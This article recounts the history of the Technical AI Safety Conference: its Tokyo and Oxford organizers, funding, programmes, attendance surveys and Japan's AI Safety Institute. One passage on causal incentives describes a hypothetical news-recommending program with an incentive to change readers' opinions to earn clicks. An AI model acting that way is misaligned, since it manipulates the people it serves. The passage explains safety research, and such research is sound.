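# The Organizers of the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), from Tokyo 2024 to Oxford 2026

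## The people and groups behind the conference

The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) is a small, free conference for researchers working to make AI systems safe. It has met three times, in Tokyo in April 2024 and April 2025 and in Oxford in May 2026. Two organizations started it and ran both Tokyo editions together. AI Safety Tokyo (also written AI Safety 東京) is a volunteer study group, and Noeon Research is a company with offices in Tokyo that is building its own AI system. Noeon organized the Oxford edition with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, according to the conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*.

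When the organizers began, Japan had little technical AI safety research and little field-building. Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not, as distinct from work on law and policy. Field-building means bringing people into a research field and supporting them there, through reading groups, courses and conferences. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, a set of slides for a forum on AI governance, Takahashi (2024) wrote that the national debate had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, copyright and false output. He added that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment, the part of the field that tries to make an AI system's goals match what people want.

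### AI Safety Tokyo

Blaine William Rogers founded AI Safety Tokyo in January 2023, the date given on its website. The group's listing on the Effective Altruism Forum dates its meetings to 2022, perhaps only because the first ones took place a few weeks before the founding. Rogers had a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and four years' experience as a machine-learning engineer, and had run reading groups at Five, a European self-driving car startup. He also spoke Japanese well enough to knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch, which he considered a more important qualification than his degree.

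Most of what follows about the first year comes from AI Safety Tokyo's funding proposal, which Rogers wrote in early 2024. He wrote that, to his knowledge and "after some light research", he was the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety when he started. That was probably too strong. Koichi Takahashi, who wrote the slides above, had written about scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018, and there was enough Japanese safety research for a session at a conference two months after the group's founding. But Rogers does seem to have been the first to offer a regular place in Tokyo to discuss AI safety in English.

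The group's main activity was a weekly *benkyoukai*, or study group, on a new paper or a development in policy. AI Safety Tokyo pitches these discussions at "an interested technical layperson" and assumes no specialist knowledge, since members come from law and philosophy as well as computing. Rogers counted 47 sessions in the first year, with 4 to 13 people at each and an average of 7. In all, 52 people came, 31 of them more than once. Four guests gave lectures: Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI; Colin Rowat of the Rakuten Institute of Technology; and two independent safety researchers, Nicky Pochinkov and Stephen Fowler. Rogers spoke to the general public at TEDxOtemachi, to undergraduates at the Shibaura Institute of Technology and to lawyers at a meeting of Meritas Asia.

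Rogers gave these figures in a request for funding. The attendance numbers are modest enough to be believable, but his claims about careers call for more caution. He credited the group with turning at least four mid-career academics and professionals into "HEAs", a Centre for Effective Altruism abbreviation for people highly engaged in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One was working closely with a new Japanese alignment organization, one was investigating a move into safety research, and one was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI laboratories. The fourth had helped teach a course on AI governance and was starting an organization to share safety practices among AI companies. Rogers called these "actual career changes", though by his own description two of the four were still looking.

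### Selling the first year

Rogers paid for all this himself. He had not sought funding at the outset because of visa problems. Once he had resolved them, he tried to recover some of the value through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects.

The instrument was an impact certificate, a kind of share in the credit for a project's good results. Investors buy part of the certificate. A philanthropist who later decides that the project did enough good to deserve a reward buys it from them, and they make a profit if the price has gone up. *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs* (Munn, 2024) lists the possible later buyers for this round, including the following year's ACX Grants, the grant programme of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

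Rogers set a minimum valuation of about $60,000, the low end of what Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and the Centre for Effective Altruism paid university group organizers for a year. He kept 99% of the certificate, the most that Manifund allowed, so investors could buy only 1%, worth about $600 at his valuation.

The price still put people off. Alyssa Riceman thought the work was valuable and deserved a good amount of retrospective funding, but she declined to invest because she doubted that a later funder would pay enough to justify the risk. Saul Munn, who had written the guide to the round's funders, put in $50 to signal interest and wrote that he would have bought more at $20,000, or even at $5,000. More fundamentally, he was wary of paying twice for past work. Rogers had finished the work before the first sale, while other projects in the round were selling certificates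 for work they had yet to do, so they would be rewarded only once, after they finished it.

A commenter named Jason asked how much of the group's first year Rogers could fairly claim. If every contributor sold a certificate for the difference they had made, funders would pay for the same results several times. Rogers first answered that every impact market has this problem. If one team invents cheap lab-grown meat while another wins animal welfare laws that make ordinary meat more expensive, nobody can say exactly who lowered meat consumption. This is correct as far as it goes, but it concedes Jason's point, since a buyer still has to choose a number. Rogers then answered directly, claiming all of the listed results except those he had explicitly credited to others. Luis Costigan, the founder of Effective Altruism Japan, vouched for this and disclosed that he was a friend.

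Rogers later agreed that the certificate was "not a great fit" for Manifund. He had applied for an ordinary ACX grant and ticked the box for the impact market "because why not".

The sale reached its minimum after Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, pledged whatever it still needed. He cited the dedication behind a weekly study group and the attention the coming conference had already drawn. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*, a prediction market on the round, resolved to "yes" for AI Safety Tokyo. Neither page records a later purchase by a philanthropist, and the amount was in any case tiny compared with the cost of a year of somebody's work. The difficulty extended beyond Rogers. Manifund reported after the round that it was "less excited by impact certs than before", because investors had shown little interest and the certificates had not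 led to better funding decisions. In a later update, Rogers wrote that Open Philanthropy had named AI Safety Tokyo on its website as the kind of work it would like to fund, but had never funded it.

A group in this position could not pay for an international conference, which is where Noeon Research came in.

### Noeon Research

Noeon Research describes itself as an international team of 30 headquartered in Tokyo on a jobs site for developers in the city. *Noeon Research*, a profile on another jobs site, Japan Dev, lists 2020 as the company's founding date, London as its global headquarters and Tokyo as its Japanese headquarters. The company does have a British arm, Noeon Research UK Ltd, which handled registrations for the Oxford conference.

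Noeon's founder and chief executive is Andrei Krutikov, a software developer. FlashIntel's *Andrei Krutikov* says he studied computational physics at Saint Petersburg State University from 2010 to 2014. This profile is a weak source because it is undated and comes from a commercial people-data service. It describes Noeon's business as automating IT labour with software that would analyse, transform and generate programming code. The company's current slogan, "Interpretable general intelligence", is much broader.

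Noeon calls its product a "graph-neuro-symbolic system". Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with explicit symbols and rules. Noeon's software takes a problem described in ordinary language and turns it into a formal ontology, a list of the kinds of things in the problem and the relations between them. It stores the ontology as a graph whose parts have types that determine how they can fit together. It then translates the graph into input for a solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying every constraint. According to Noeon, large language models can learn and manipulate the graph, and people can inspect, audit and reverse every step.

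That would be an advantage over a language model that produces an answer directly, because a person could find the step where the reasoning went wrong. The problem could still be translated badly at the start, and the solver would then solve the wrong problem. Neither jobs page includes test results, so the company's own statement is the only support for the claim to "general capabilities". Noeon Research's *Senior Backend Engineer, Automated Reasoning (Rust)* does fit the design, since it advertises for the sort of programmer who would build the solver side.

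Three people on AI Safety Tokyo's "Members and Honoured Guests" page have posts at Noeon: Rogers as research communications officer, Kaitlan Melone as operations and talent acquisition liaison, and Krutikov as chief executive. The heading covers a wide range of involvement (Yudkowsky is also listed), so Krutikov's inclusion does not show that he helped run the group. The Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* does, however, list Rogers and Melone as hosts of the second conference.

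It is unclear when Rogers joined Noeon. The membership page is undated, and his proposal of early 2024 set out his work history at some length but mentioned Noeon only as a collaborator on the conference. The first public notice, AI Safety Tokyo's *Announcing TAIS 2024* of 6 November 2023, named AI Safety Tokyo as host and Noeon as sponsor, but after the event the two presented themselves as joint organizers. If Rogers was already on Noeon's staff in November, the company was sponsoring its own employee's project. If he joined later, Noeon hired the organizer of an event it had chosen to back, and AI Safety Tokyo would have been considerably more independent of Noeon when the conference took shape.

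Noeon's involvement matters because the company is trying to build general AI, the kind of system that many safety researchers worry about most. Noeon argues that safety and capability depend on the same property, and writes that it focuses on interpretability "in order to unlock capabilities safely". A firm that believes this has good reason to want interpretability researchers at the conference. A sceptic could point instead to the organizers' own goals. AI Safety Tokyo's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* lists four, the third of which was to establish "a good international reputation" for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon. Being associated with speakers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind could help a young company recruit engineers, and one of the two Noeon employees on the 2025 event worked in recruitment.

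The sceptical case is an inference from the organizers' own words. The commenters who criticized Rogers's certificate in detail raised no objections to Noeon, which the proposal named openly. The organizers could easily have had both motives, and they at least published the less flattering one.

### JAC 2023 and the AI Alignment Network

Before TAIS, Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and Araya, a Tokyo company working on AI and neuroscience, held a conference to bring Western and Japanese AI safety researchers together. The Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC 2023) took place in central Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Safety research in Japan and the West had "progressed mostly independently", according to the conference's *Event details*, and the hosts wanted to connect the two. In its announcement, Conjecture said it aimed to show Japanese researchers the problem of controlling AI and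 to give Western researchers "exposure to a different set of AI safety thoughts from Japan".

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, opened the first day with a talk. Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, then held a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. Introductory talks and small groups followed. Much of the second day consisted of participants' talks on machine consciousness, AI governance and the arguments for expecting misaligned AI. The hosts had planned for 30 to 40 people and later expected about 50, but 65 took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker for work on catastrophic risks, covered event costs and some travel.

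Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that 91% of survey respondents would recommend the event to a friend, and that nearly all the Japanese respondents felt they knew more about alignment than before. Western participants tended to rate the event lower, and one found it no help at all. Conjecture concluded that people who already knew the field had probably made no progress in their research ideas, because so much of the programme was spent introducing the subject to everyone else.

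The introduction had been too fast and too technical for its audience, and the word "alignment" translated poorly into Japanese. Conjecture also faced a difference in outlook that a better presentation would not have resolved, because many Japanese participants expected a superintelligent machine to live in harmony with people by default. The hosts had scheduled their event for the same weekend as one at RIKEN, the national research institute, so some RIKEN researchers did not attend.

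Conjecture could not tell whether the conference had started something lasting or had merely got a few students and companies talking. There were early signs of a lasting effect. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and participants set up a Slack channel that drew nearly 150 members. One of the channel's founders, Masayuki "Moon" Nagai, was also a member of AI Safety Tokyo. Rogers and his colleagues planned TAIS with the postmortem's main complaint in mind, and took care to make it worthwhile for experienced researchers.

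JAC 2023 also led to the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that does research, builds a community and explains AI alignment to the public. Takahashi, who works at RIKEN and Keio University, chairs it. Kanai is a co-founder, and the directors in 2024 were Ippei Fujisawa of Araya, Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and Yusuke Hayashi, then of Digital Design. In slides from June 2024, Takahashi dated ALIGN's establishment to September 2024. That is either a mistake or the date of a planned formality, because Rogers was already describing ALIGN as a working organization early that year. Rogers called it a funding body, whereas Takahashi listed research, study groups, webinars and a contest, but no grants.

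ALIGN grew quickly. Takahashi counted about 100 active members in its Slack workspace, and a year later Hayashi (2025) reported more than 290 community members, though the second count may include people who rarely took part. Japanese researchers led ALIGN, and in the summer of 2024 it was preparing a Japanese-language introductory course on alignment. This made it a natural partner for an English-speaking group founded by a foreigner.

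ALIGN became one of three partners in the first TAIS. Reaktor Japan, the local branch of a Finnish software consultancy, joined Noeon as a sponsor, according to AI Safety Tokyo's *TAIS 2024*. One of Reaktor's engineers, Esa Koskinen, belonged to the study group. The AI Industry Foundation, which Rogers later called "short-lived", worked with AI Safety Tokyo on 14 seminars about generative AI for business people. By Rogers's count, the seminars reached 31 people.

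## The first conference, Tokyo, April 2024

AI Safety Tokyo planned TAIS 2024 as a one-day event. In a notice of 6 November 2023, it set the date as 5 April 2024 and offered 150 free places. The conference grew to two days and took place on 5 and 6 April at the Plaza Heisei conference hall in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. AI Safety Tokyo published its report on the event on 18 July 2024.

The organizers took submissions of papers and extended abstracts until 31 January 2024, and Noeon offered to cover travel and accommodation for all authors whose presentations were accepted. This was probably the most important item in the budget, since the conference was free and a long flight away for most safety researchers. The July report does not include the total Noeon spent.

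### The case for Tokyo and the four aims

In the November notice, AI Safety Tokyo argued that a conference in Tokyo would give foreign researchers access to Japan's specialists in singular learning theory (a branch of statistics), collective behaviour, artificial life and consciousness. It thought these specialists were "often overlooked outside of Japan". The organizers particularly encouraged submissions from artificial-life researchers who would not otherwise have considered a safety conference.

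The July report listed four aims:

1. to show Japanese researchers who were new to the field how safety researchers work;
2. to let established safety researchers exchange ideas;
3. to win AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon a good name abroad;
4. to create a "Schelling conference" for technical AI safety.

The last term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking to each other. A Schelling conference is one that people attend because they expect everyone else in the field to be there.

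The two documents differ in emphasis. In the November document, foreigners were to learn from Japanese specialists. The first of the four aims in the July document was for Japanese newcomers to learn from established safety researchers, most of whom worked abroad. None of the four aims mentions Japanese research. The second could include it, but the programme suggests that ideas mostly came into Japan from abroad.

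### The programme

The conference had 18 talks in six research areas. AI Safety Tokyo named nine of the speakers and their employers but did not say which area each speaker covered, so only some can be matched to an area with confidence.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by breaking it into parts and tracing how they interact. Hoagy Cunningham of Anthropic works in this area, and in 2023 he and his colleagues published early work on sparse autoencoders. These address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of the patterns match concepts that a person can recognize. The method was a major focus of the field in 2024, and by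 the end of that year *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024) had reviewed how well it worked and what its biggest problems were.

Developmental interpretability, which the organizers listed as a branch of mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden came from Timaeus, a research group founded six months earlier to pursue this approach. *Timaeus's First Four Months* had already listed the Tokyo conference among the group's planned talks, alongside engagements with two other organizations.

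Their work rests on singular learning theory, the first item in AI Safety Tokyo's case for Tokyo. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory with his students and collaborators over about 20 years. In episode 31 (2024) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to yield non-trivial results about neural networks. The classical formulas fail for neural networks because they assume that different parameter settings produce different predictions, and in a neural network many settings produce the same ones.

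Watanabe's replacement scores a model, after *n* training examples, at roughly *nL* + *λ* log *n*, where a lower score is better. *L* is the average error at the best parameter setting, and *λ*, the learning coefficient, measures the model's effective complexity. *λ* is *d*/2 in a classical model with *d* parameters, but it can be far smaller in a neural network. Researchers estimate *λ* repeatedly during training, and a sudden change suggests that the network's internal organization has changed.

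The theory was Japanese, but the best-known people presenting work based on it in Tokyo were visitors. They could connect with local work that was very close to what Timaeus does. Takahashi's slides of June 2024 describe a project at ALIGN that tracked learning coefficients during training to find when a transformer (the type of network behind language models) learns structure in its data. Yusuke Hayashi and his colleagues already had a paper on it under review.

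Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. One approach is to have a second AI system criticize the first one's answer, so a person only has to judge the criticism.

Agent foundations is more abstract. Researchers in this area use mathematics to ask what it means for a system to have goals, how it should reason about a world it is part of, and whether it would keep its goals if it could rewrite its own code. The organizers put causal incentives and artificial life, two narrower areas, under this heading.

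Researchers on causal incentives diagram the causes and effects involved in a decision to find out which things an AI system would gain by influencing. Suppose a program chooses news articles and earns a reward for every click. If its choices affect readers' opinions, and those opinions affect what they click on, the program may have an incentive to change them, whether or not its designers intended this. James Fox of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers, had published on such causal models and probably spoke about them.

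Artificial life, or ALIFE, is the study of lifelike behaviour in software, robots and chemical systems. It matters to safety because simple parts following simple rules can together behave as if they had a purpose that nobody gave them. Manuel Baltieri of Araya, the only one of the nine named speakers from a Japanese organization, most likely spoke in this area or on agent foundations more generally. Consciousness, which the November notice also listed as a Japanese speciality, was not a research area on the programme.

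The other named speakers in technical research were Noah Y. Siegel of Google DeepMind, Scott Emmons of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Takahashi's slides from June 2024 list Hendrycks as an external adviser to ALIGN, but it is unclear whether he took on the role before or after the conference.

### Ryan Kidd on training safety researchers

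Ryan Kidd's talk on the first morning did not fit any of the six areas. Kidd co-directed MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors and gives them seminars, workshops and contacts in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the abstract preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Ryan Kidd*, MATS had run five times since early 2022, with 213 scholars and 47 mentors, and its former scholars had joined nearly every major AI safety initiative and founded several new ones. Kidd promised to explain what MATS had learned about selecting and developing researchers.

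The subject suited Japan, which had few safety researchers and no comparable programme. It also led to the clearest follow-up from the conference. Kidd's *Talks & Presentations* lists a second talk, on 13 June 2024, to ALIGN, some of whose representatives he had met at TAIS. He told them that MATS had no scholars from Japan and that he would like more applicants. He also recommended running introductory and technical courses in Japanese, opening a shared office for safety researchers, and inviting visiting researchers from Japan's best technical AI programmes. ALIGN was already about to start an introductory course, so that course did not result from his advice.

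### The submissions and the two prize posters

The organizers received 25 submissions and judged 19 of them relevant. They offered five authors a talk and the other 14 a poster. Seven of the 14 presented their posters, two of them in absentia, and two of the seven shared the prize for best poster. The conference was non-archival, so it published no proceedings and let authors present work they had published or planned to publish elsewhere. Both winning papers were already public.

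Fazl Barez won for *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024), written with Michelle Lo, who contributed equally, and Shay Cohen. They tested whether deleting the neurons that represent a concept removes the concept permanently. They trained three small language models, including DistilBERT (66 million parameters), to pick out names of people, places and organizations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model.

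DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines how many names a model finds with how many of its answers are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion. Two more passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. The concept reappeared in earlier layers of the network, often in neurons that had responded to something similar. These neurons then represented a mixture of their original concept and the relearned one.

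This matters for safety because developers might hope to delete dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. If a little more training restores the knowledge, deletion offers weak protection. The experiment made recovery fairly easy, though, because Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the same task that the deletion had damaged. Oddly, in DistilGPT2, another of the three models, deleting neurons at random did more harm than deleting the place-name neurons. Lo and colleagues wrote that they had expected this, but the result makes it harder to believe that the method had found the neurons that mattered most in that model.

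Alex Spies won for work on mazes. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to find the shortest path through a maze. The model received the maze as text, with a shuffled list of connected squares followed by a start and a finish. They wanted to know whether the model built an internal map. For each square and direction, they trained a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal activity by a fixed set of weights and predicts a wall if the result is above 0.5. The probes could reconstruct the whole maze as early as the second layer, using only the activity at the token that marks the beginning of the path.

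They also found "adjacency heads", components that looked up the squares reachable in one step from the current position. During training, the model became better at unfamiliar mazes at about the same time as its map became easier to read. But the model did not always follow its map. On one set of six-by-six mazes, the larger model reached the finish 99.2% of the time but avoided passing through walls only 84.0% of the time.

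A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues left the question of use to later experiments. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* addressed this question in December 2024. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) credits Spies and his co-authors with using sparse autoencoders to show that maze-solving transformers rely on their internal maps.

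TAIS gave a prize and an audience to a collaboration between Britain and Japan that already existed. The maze paper lists Spies at both Imperial College London and the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, where one of his co-authors, Katsumi Inoue, also worked. This might look like an example of what the organizers wanted, but the paper appeared in December 2023, four months before the conference.

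### Who came

AI Safety Tokyo counted 105 people in the hall, including speakers, 45 fewer than planned. This was still a respectable size for a specialist event. The Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024, held in July just before one of the world's largest machine-learning conferences, drew 129.

About 400 people opened the live streams, but no more than 18 watched at once. If the streams ran for eight hours on each of the two days, the average viewer watched for at most 43 minutes.

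Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals, and only 20% were native Japanese speakers. The organizers had tried to reach a Japanese audience by contacting universities and media outlets directly and issuing their website, press releases and official messages in both Japanese and English. AI Safety Tokyo thanked Effective Altruism Japan for translation. The organizers had considered simultaneous interpretation of the talks but found it too expensive.

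AI Safety Tokyo offered two explanations for the low share. Japanese speakers who would not have enjoyed a conference in English may have stayed away, or AI safety may have interested foreigners in Japan more than it interested Japanese people. Both could be true. In the survey, people with weaker English found the talks harder to follow but were about as satisfied as other attendees. The first explanation would account for this, since those who would have struggled most probably did not attend.

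### What the survey can support

After the conference, the organizers sent attendees a questionnaire and received 68 replies. They gave the response rate as 58%, but 68 out of 105 is 65%. A rate of 58% would fit 61 replies, or an audience of about 117. Of the 19 speakers, 15 replied, and 13 of those felt that the conference had been worth the preparation and whatever else they could have done with the time. AI Safety Tokyo wrote that even if all the speakers who didn't reply disagreed, "at least 70%" would have found it worthwhile, but 13 out of 19 is 68%. Neither error changes the results much.

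A more serious limitation is that people who enjoyed an event are more likely to fill in a form about it, and speakers whose flights the sponsor had paid for may have been reluctant to complain to their hosts. AI Safety Tokyo acknowledged the first problem, and suggested that speakers who regretted coming might also have thought the survey a waste of time.

About 45% of respondents, or about 31 people, reported meeting a new research collaborator. The share of the whole audience was between about 30% and 65%, depending on how many of the 37 people who did not reply had also met one. Even the low figure is a good result for two days, provided that respondents meant by "collaborator" someone they would actually work with. The organizers had hoped for more. They also noticed that researchers with a high h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written, were much less likely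 to report a new collaborator. These researchers may already have had all the collaborators they needed.

AI Safety Tokyo concluded that it had "certainly achieved" the first three aims and that the fourth remained to be seen. The evidence is strongest for the second aim, sharing ideas among established researchers. Every respondent, including the speakers, reported learning something new, and 13 speakers said the trip had been worthwhile, whereas experienced participants at JAC 2023 had complained. "Established" applies only loosely, though, because just 13 respondents had published AI safety research, so at least two of the 15 speakers who replied had not.

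The evidence that the conference met its first aim is weaker than the organizers believed. Of the 68 respondents, 26 described themselves as new to AI safety, and they had no more trouble with the talks than the specialists did. But the aim concerned *Japanese* researchers new to the field, and AI Safety Tokyo did not report how many of the 26 were Japanese. If native Japanese speakers made up 20% of respondents too, there were about 14 of them, and some presumably knew the field already. The conference may have helped those few newcomers a lot, but it could not have introduced many Japanese researchers to AI safety.

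People who had just attended a free conference were poor judges of the organizers' reputation. The willingness of researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind to speak is better evidence, although it reflects others' reputations, which the organizers could draw on, as much as their own.

When asked what the organizers should do more of, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% unstructured networking, and 30% lectures. Several wrote that the conversations had been the most useful part, or that another day would have led to more joint work.

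In July 2024 AI Safety Tokyo thought it was too early to know whether the new collaborations would produce important research. Kidd later spoke to ALIGN, and Barez returned to speak at the Oxford edition in 2026. Timaeus grew from four people to eight by the end of its first full year, and *Timaeus in 2024* reports that it had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a paper by Timaeus and ALIGN, or by any other pair of participants, to a meeting at the conference. Such a paper may still exist, because researchers seldom record where they met a co-author.

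## The second Tokyo conference and the ties to Japan's AI Safety Institute

On 11 October 2024, six months after the first conference, the organizers opened submissions for a second. They asked for papers of up to eight pages on new research, due by 1 January 2025, and planned to hold the event on Saturday 19 April.

The call for papers again covered interpretability, scalable oversight, agent foundations and artificial life, and it added AI governance and a category for machine consciousness and the ethics of how people and machines treat each other. The organizers would also consider work on any other subject if an author could show that it would advance AI safety in Japan, and they welcomed position papers on subjects little known to Japanese researchers.

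A team of editors would judge each paper on its originality, technical strength and relevance, without peer review. They expected to offer most accepted authors a poster and, in rare cases, to ask an author to lead a workshop of one or two hours. TAIS was still non-archival, but the organizers would no longer take work that a peer-reviewed journal or conference had already published or accepted. The call did not repeat Noeon's 2024 offer to pay for presenters' travel.

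### Half a day at Tokyo Midtown

The conference took place on 12 April 2025, a week earlier than planned, at Tokyo Midtown Tower in Akasaka. It ran from noon to 5 p.m. The agenda on the event page began with half an hour for a welcome, one talk and the sponsors, followed by two workshops of an hour and three-quarters each, with a 45-minute lunch between them. An evening social followed, with room for 80 people.

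Ryota Kanai of Araya and ALIGN led the first workshop, on global workspace theory and its possible implications for conscious AI and brain-to-brain interfaces. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, most of them unconscious. These compete for access to a shared workspace, and information that gains access becomes available to all the other processes, which makes it conscious. The theory interests AI researchers because engineers could build the architecture it describes. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine built this way would experience anything.

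Adam Gleave, chief executive of the Berkeley research non-profit FAR.AI, led the second workshop, "Securing Advanced AI: Capabilities, Risks and Solutions". He had worked on finding weaknesses in otherwise strong systems, including Go programs that could beat any human player.

The 2024 programme did not cover consciousness, but in 2025 a Japanese researcher had half of the main programme to discuss it. One workshop was led from Japan and one from the United States, so the second conference was closer than the first to an exchange between equals, though it was much smaller.

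The new format only partly followed the 2024 survey, in which twice as many people had asked for more structured networking as for more lectures. The organizers replaced 18 talks with two workshops. Several respondents had wanted an extra day, but the conference shrank from two days to five hours. Lunch was the only part of those five hours set aside for meeting people. The social added three hours, but if the conference was full, a third of the attendees would have had to miss it. The workshops may have given people a chance to work together, depending on how Kanai and Gleave ran them. The agenda had no poster session, so any accepted authors who brought posters probably showed them over lunch.

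### Why 169 is not a head count

The event page lists 169 people as "went", although the room had 120 seats. The number comes from registrations on Luma, the sign-up website. Luma changes "going" to "went" once an event is over, so the 169 would include anyone who registered and stayed home without cancelling. Before the event, the Technical AI Safety Conference page showed 203 people as "going", with the event full and a waiting list open. The other 34 had probably cancelled.

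The organizers seem to have accepted more registrations than they had seats because many people who sign up for free events do not come. If they kept to their limit, the room held at most about 120 people at once, and possibly far fewer. After the first conference, AI Safety Tokyo published a head count and survey results. Its later progress update links to that report for 2024 but only to the conference website for 2025, so it is unclear whether the second conference was larger than the first, which drew 105 people.

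### Rogers's return to the UK

Rogers moved back to the UK in late 2024, between the call for papers and the conference. In the same update, AI Safety Tokyo wrote that it had "survived a soft change in leadership", but did not say who had taken over or what "soft" meant. Rogers and Kaitlan Melone of Noeon still hosted the conference in April.

The study group had met almost weekly in its first year, but by the time of the update it was planning monthly seminars. Attendance still averaged seven. AI Safety Tokyo counted 54 new participants since the first year, of whom 16 (30%) had come more than once. Its updated totals of 100 participants and 52 repeat attendees imply that 36 of the 46 first-year participants (78%) had come more than once, though Rogers's earlier funding proposal had put that share at about 60%. The recent newcomers had had less time to return and fewer meetings to attend,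 so their lower return rate does not necessarily mean that the seminars had become less interesting.

### What J-AISI is

The Japanese government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, or Japan AISI) on 14 February 2024, according to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024*. The first TAIS took place seven weeks later. Around the time of the AI Safety Summit in England in November 2023, Britain and the United States had decided to create similar institutes, and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for a Japanese one the following month.

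J-AISI is a joint project of twelve government ministries and agencies and five public organizations, according to Japan AISI's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). One of the five, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), houses the secretariat. IPA is under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee chaired by J-AISI's director decides on projects.

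The director is Akiko Murakami, who worked at IBM Japan from 1999 and joined the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), the Japanese version of the same overview, shows that she is still the Sompo group's chief data officer. Her three deputies are Kenji Hiramoto, Satoshi Sekine and Suguru Nishimura, who also runs the secretariat.

The institute's job is to support the government with research and standards, act as Japan's hub for AI safety, and work with similar bodies abroad. Most of its output is practical guidance for companies. One guide sets out what to check when evaluating an AI system, and another explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 J-AISI released a free tool for running tests based on the two guides, with source code and test data that companies can adapt.

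J-AISI uses "AI safety" in a broader sense than the organizers of TAIS do. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines the term to cover fairness, privacy, security and transparency, with the aim of reducing physical, psychological and economic risks to society. Technical AI safety could fit within this definition, but J-AISI has also published guides to data quality and to appointing a chief AI officer, which would have been out of place at TAIS 2024.

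### Its staff and budget

J-AISI is small, but its funding has recently grown a lot. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute, lists 31 staff in April 2026, some of whom also held posts at IPA or RIKEN. J-AISI's own report, published a week before the plan, gives the number as about 30. The British institute had more than 200. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for the British figure, but the draft plan's targets are lower, at 60 staff in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year.

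J-AISI's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. In the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, the government set aside ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) to strengthen it, more than 20 times as much. But supplementary budgets are one-off additions, and in April the Cabinet Office was still looking for a stable source of funding. Part of the ¥8.8 billion is for research on robot safety that J-AISI will commission from a national research institute.

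Japan's Cabinet Office found that J-AISI's earlier resources had not given it the people and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, so it had produced only guides for companies. The National Institute of Informatics had built datasets, and contractors including the electronics company NEC had built an automatic testing tool, which J-AISI then released under its own name. However, an OECD analyst's entry, *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), lists "conducting model evaluation studies" among J-AISI's activities. The analyst may have been thinking of the joint tests that J-AISI carries out with institutes in other countries, which would make the two accounts easier to reconcile.

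The Cabinet Office was arguing for a stronger institute, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. But it had little to gain from exaggerating the failings of a body it helps to direct.

### Contacts between J-AISI and the organizers

Esa Koskinen, the Reaktor engineer from the study group who now directs AI Safety Tokyo as a volunteer, gave the most informative account of the relationship. In a 2026 appeal for money for Japanese safety groups, he wrote that collaboration with J-AISI was "mostly limited to running events together". He had some reason to play the link down, because he was explaining why J-AISI could not be expected to pay for groups like his. But he also had a reason to play it up, since a volunteer group gains prestige from working with a government institute. The two organizations have therefore probably held events together and done little else, although he did not name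 any of the events.

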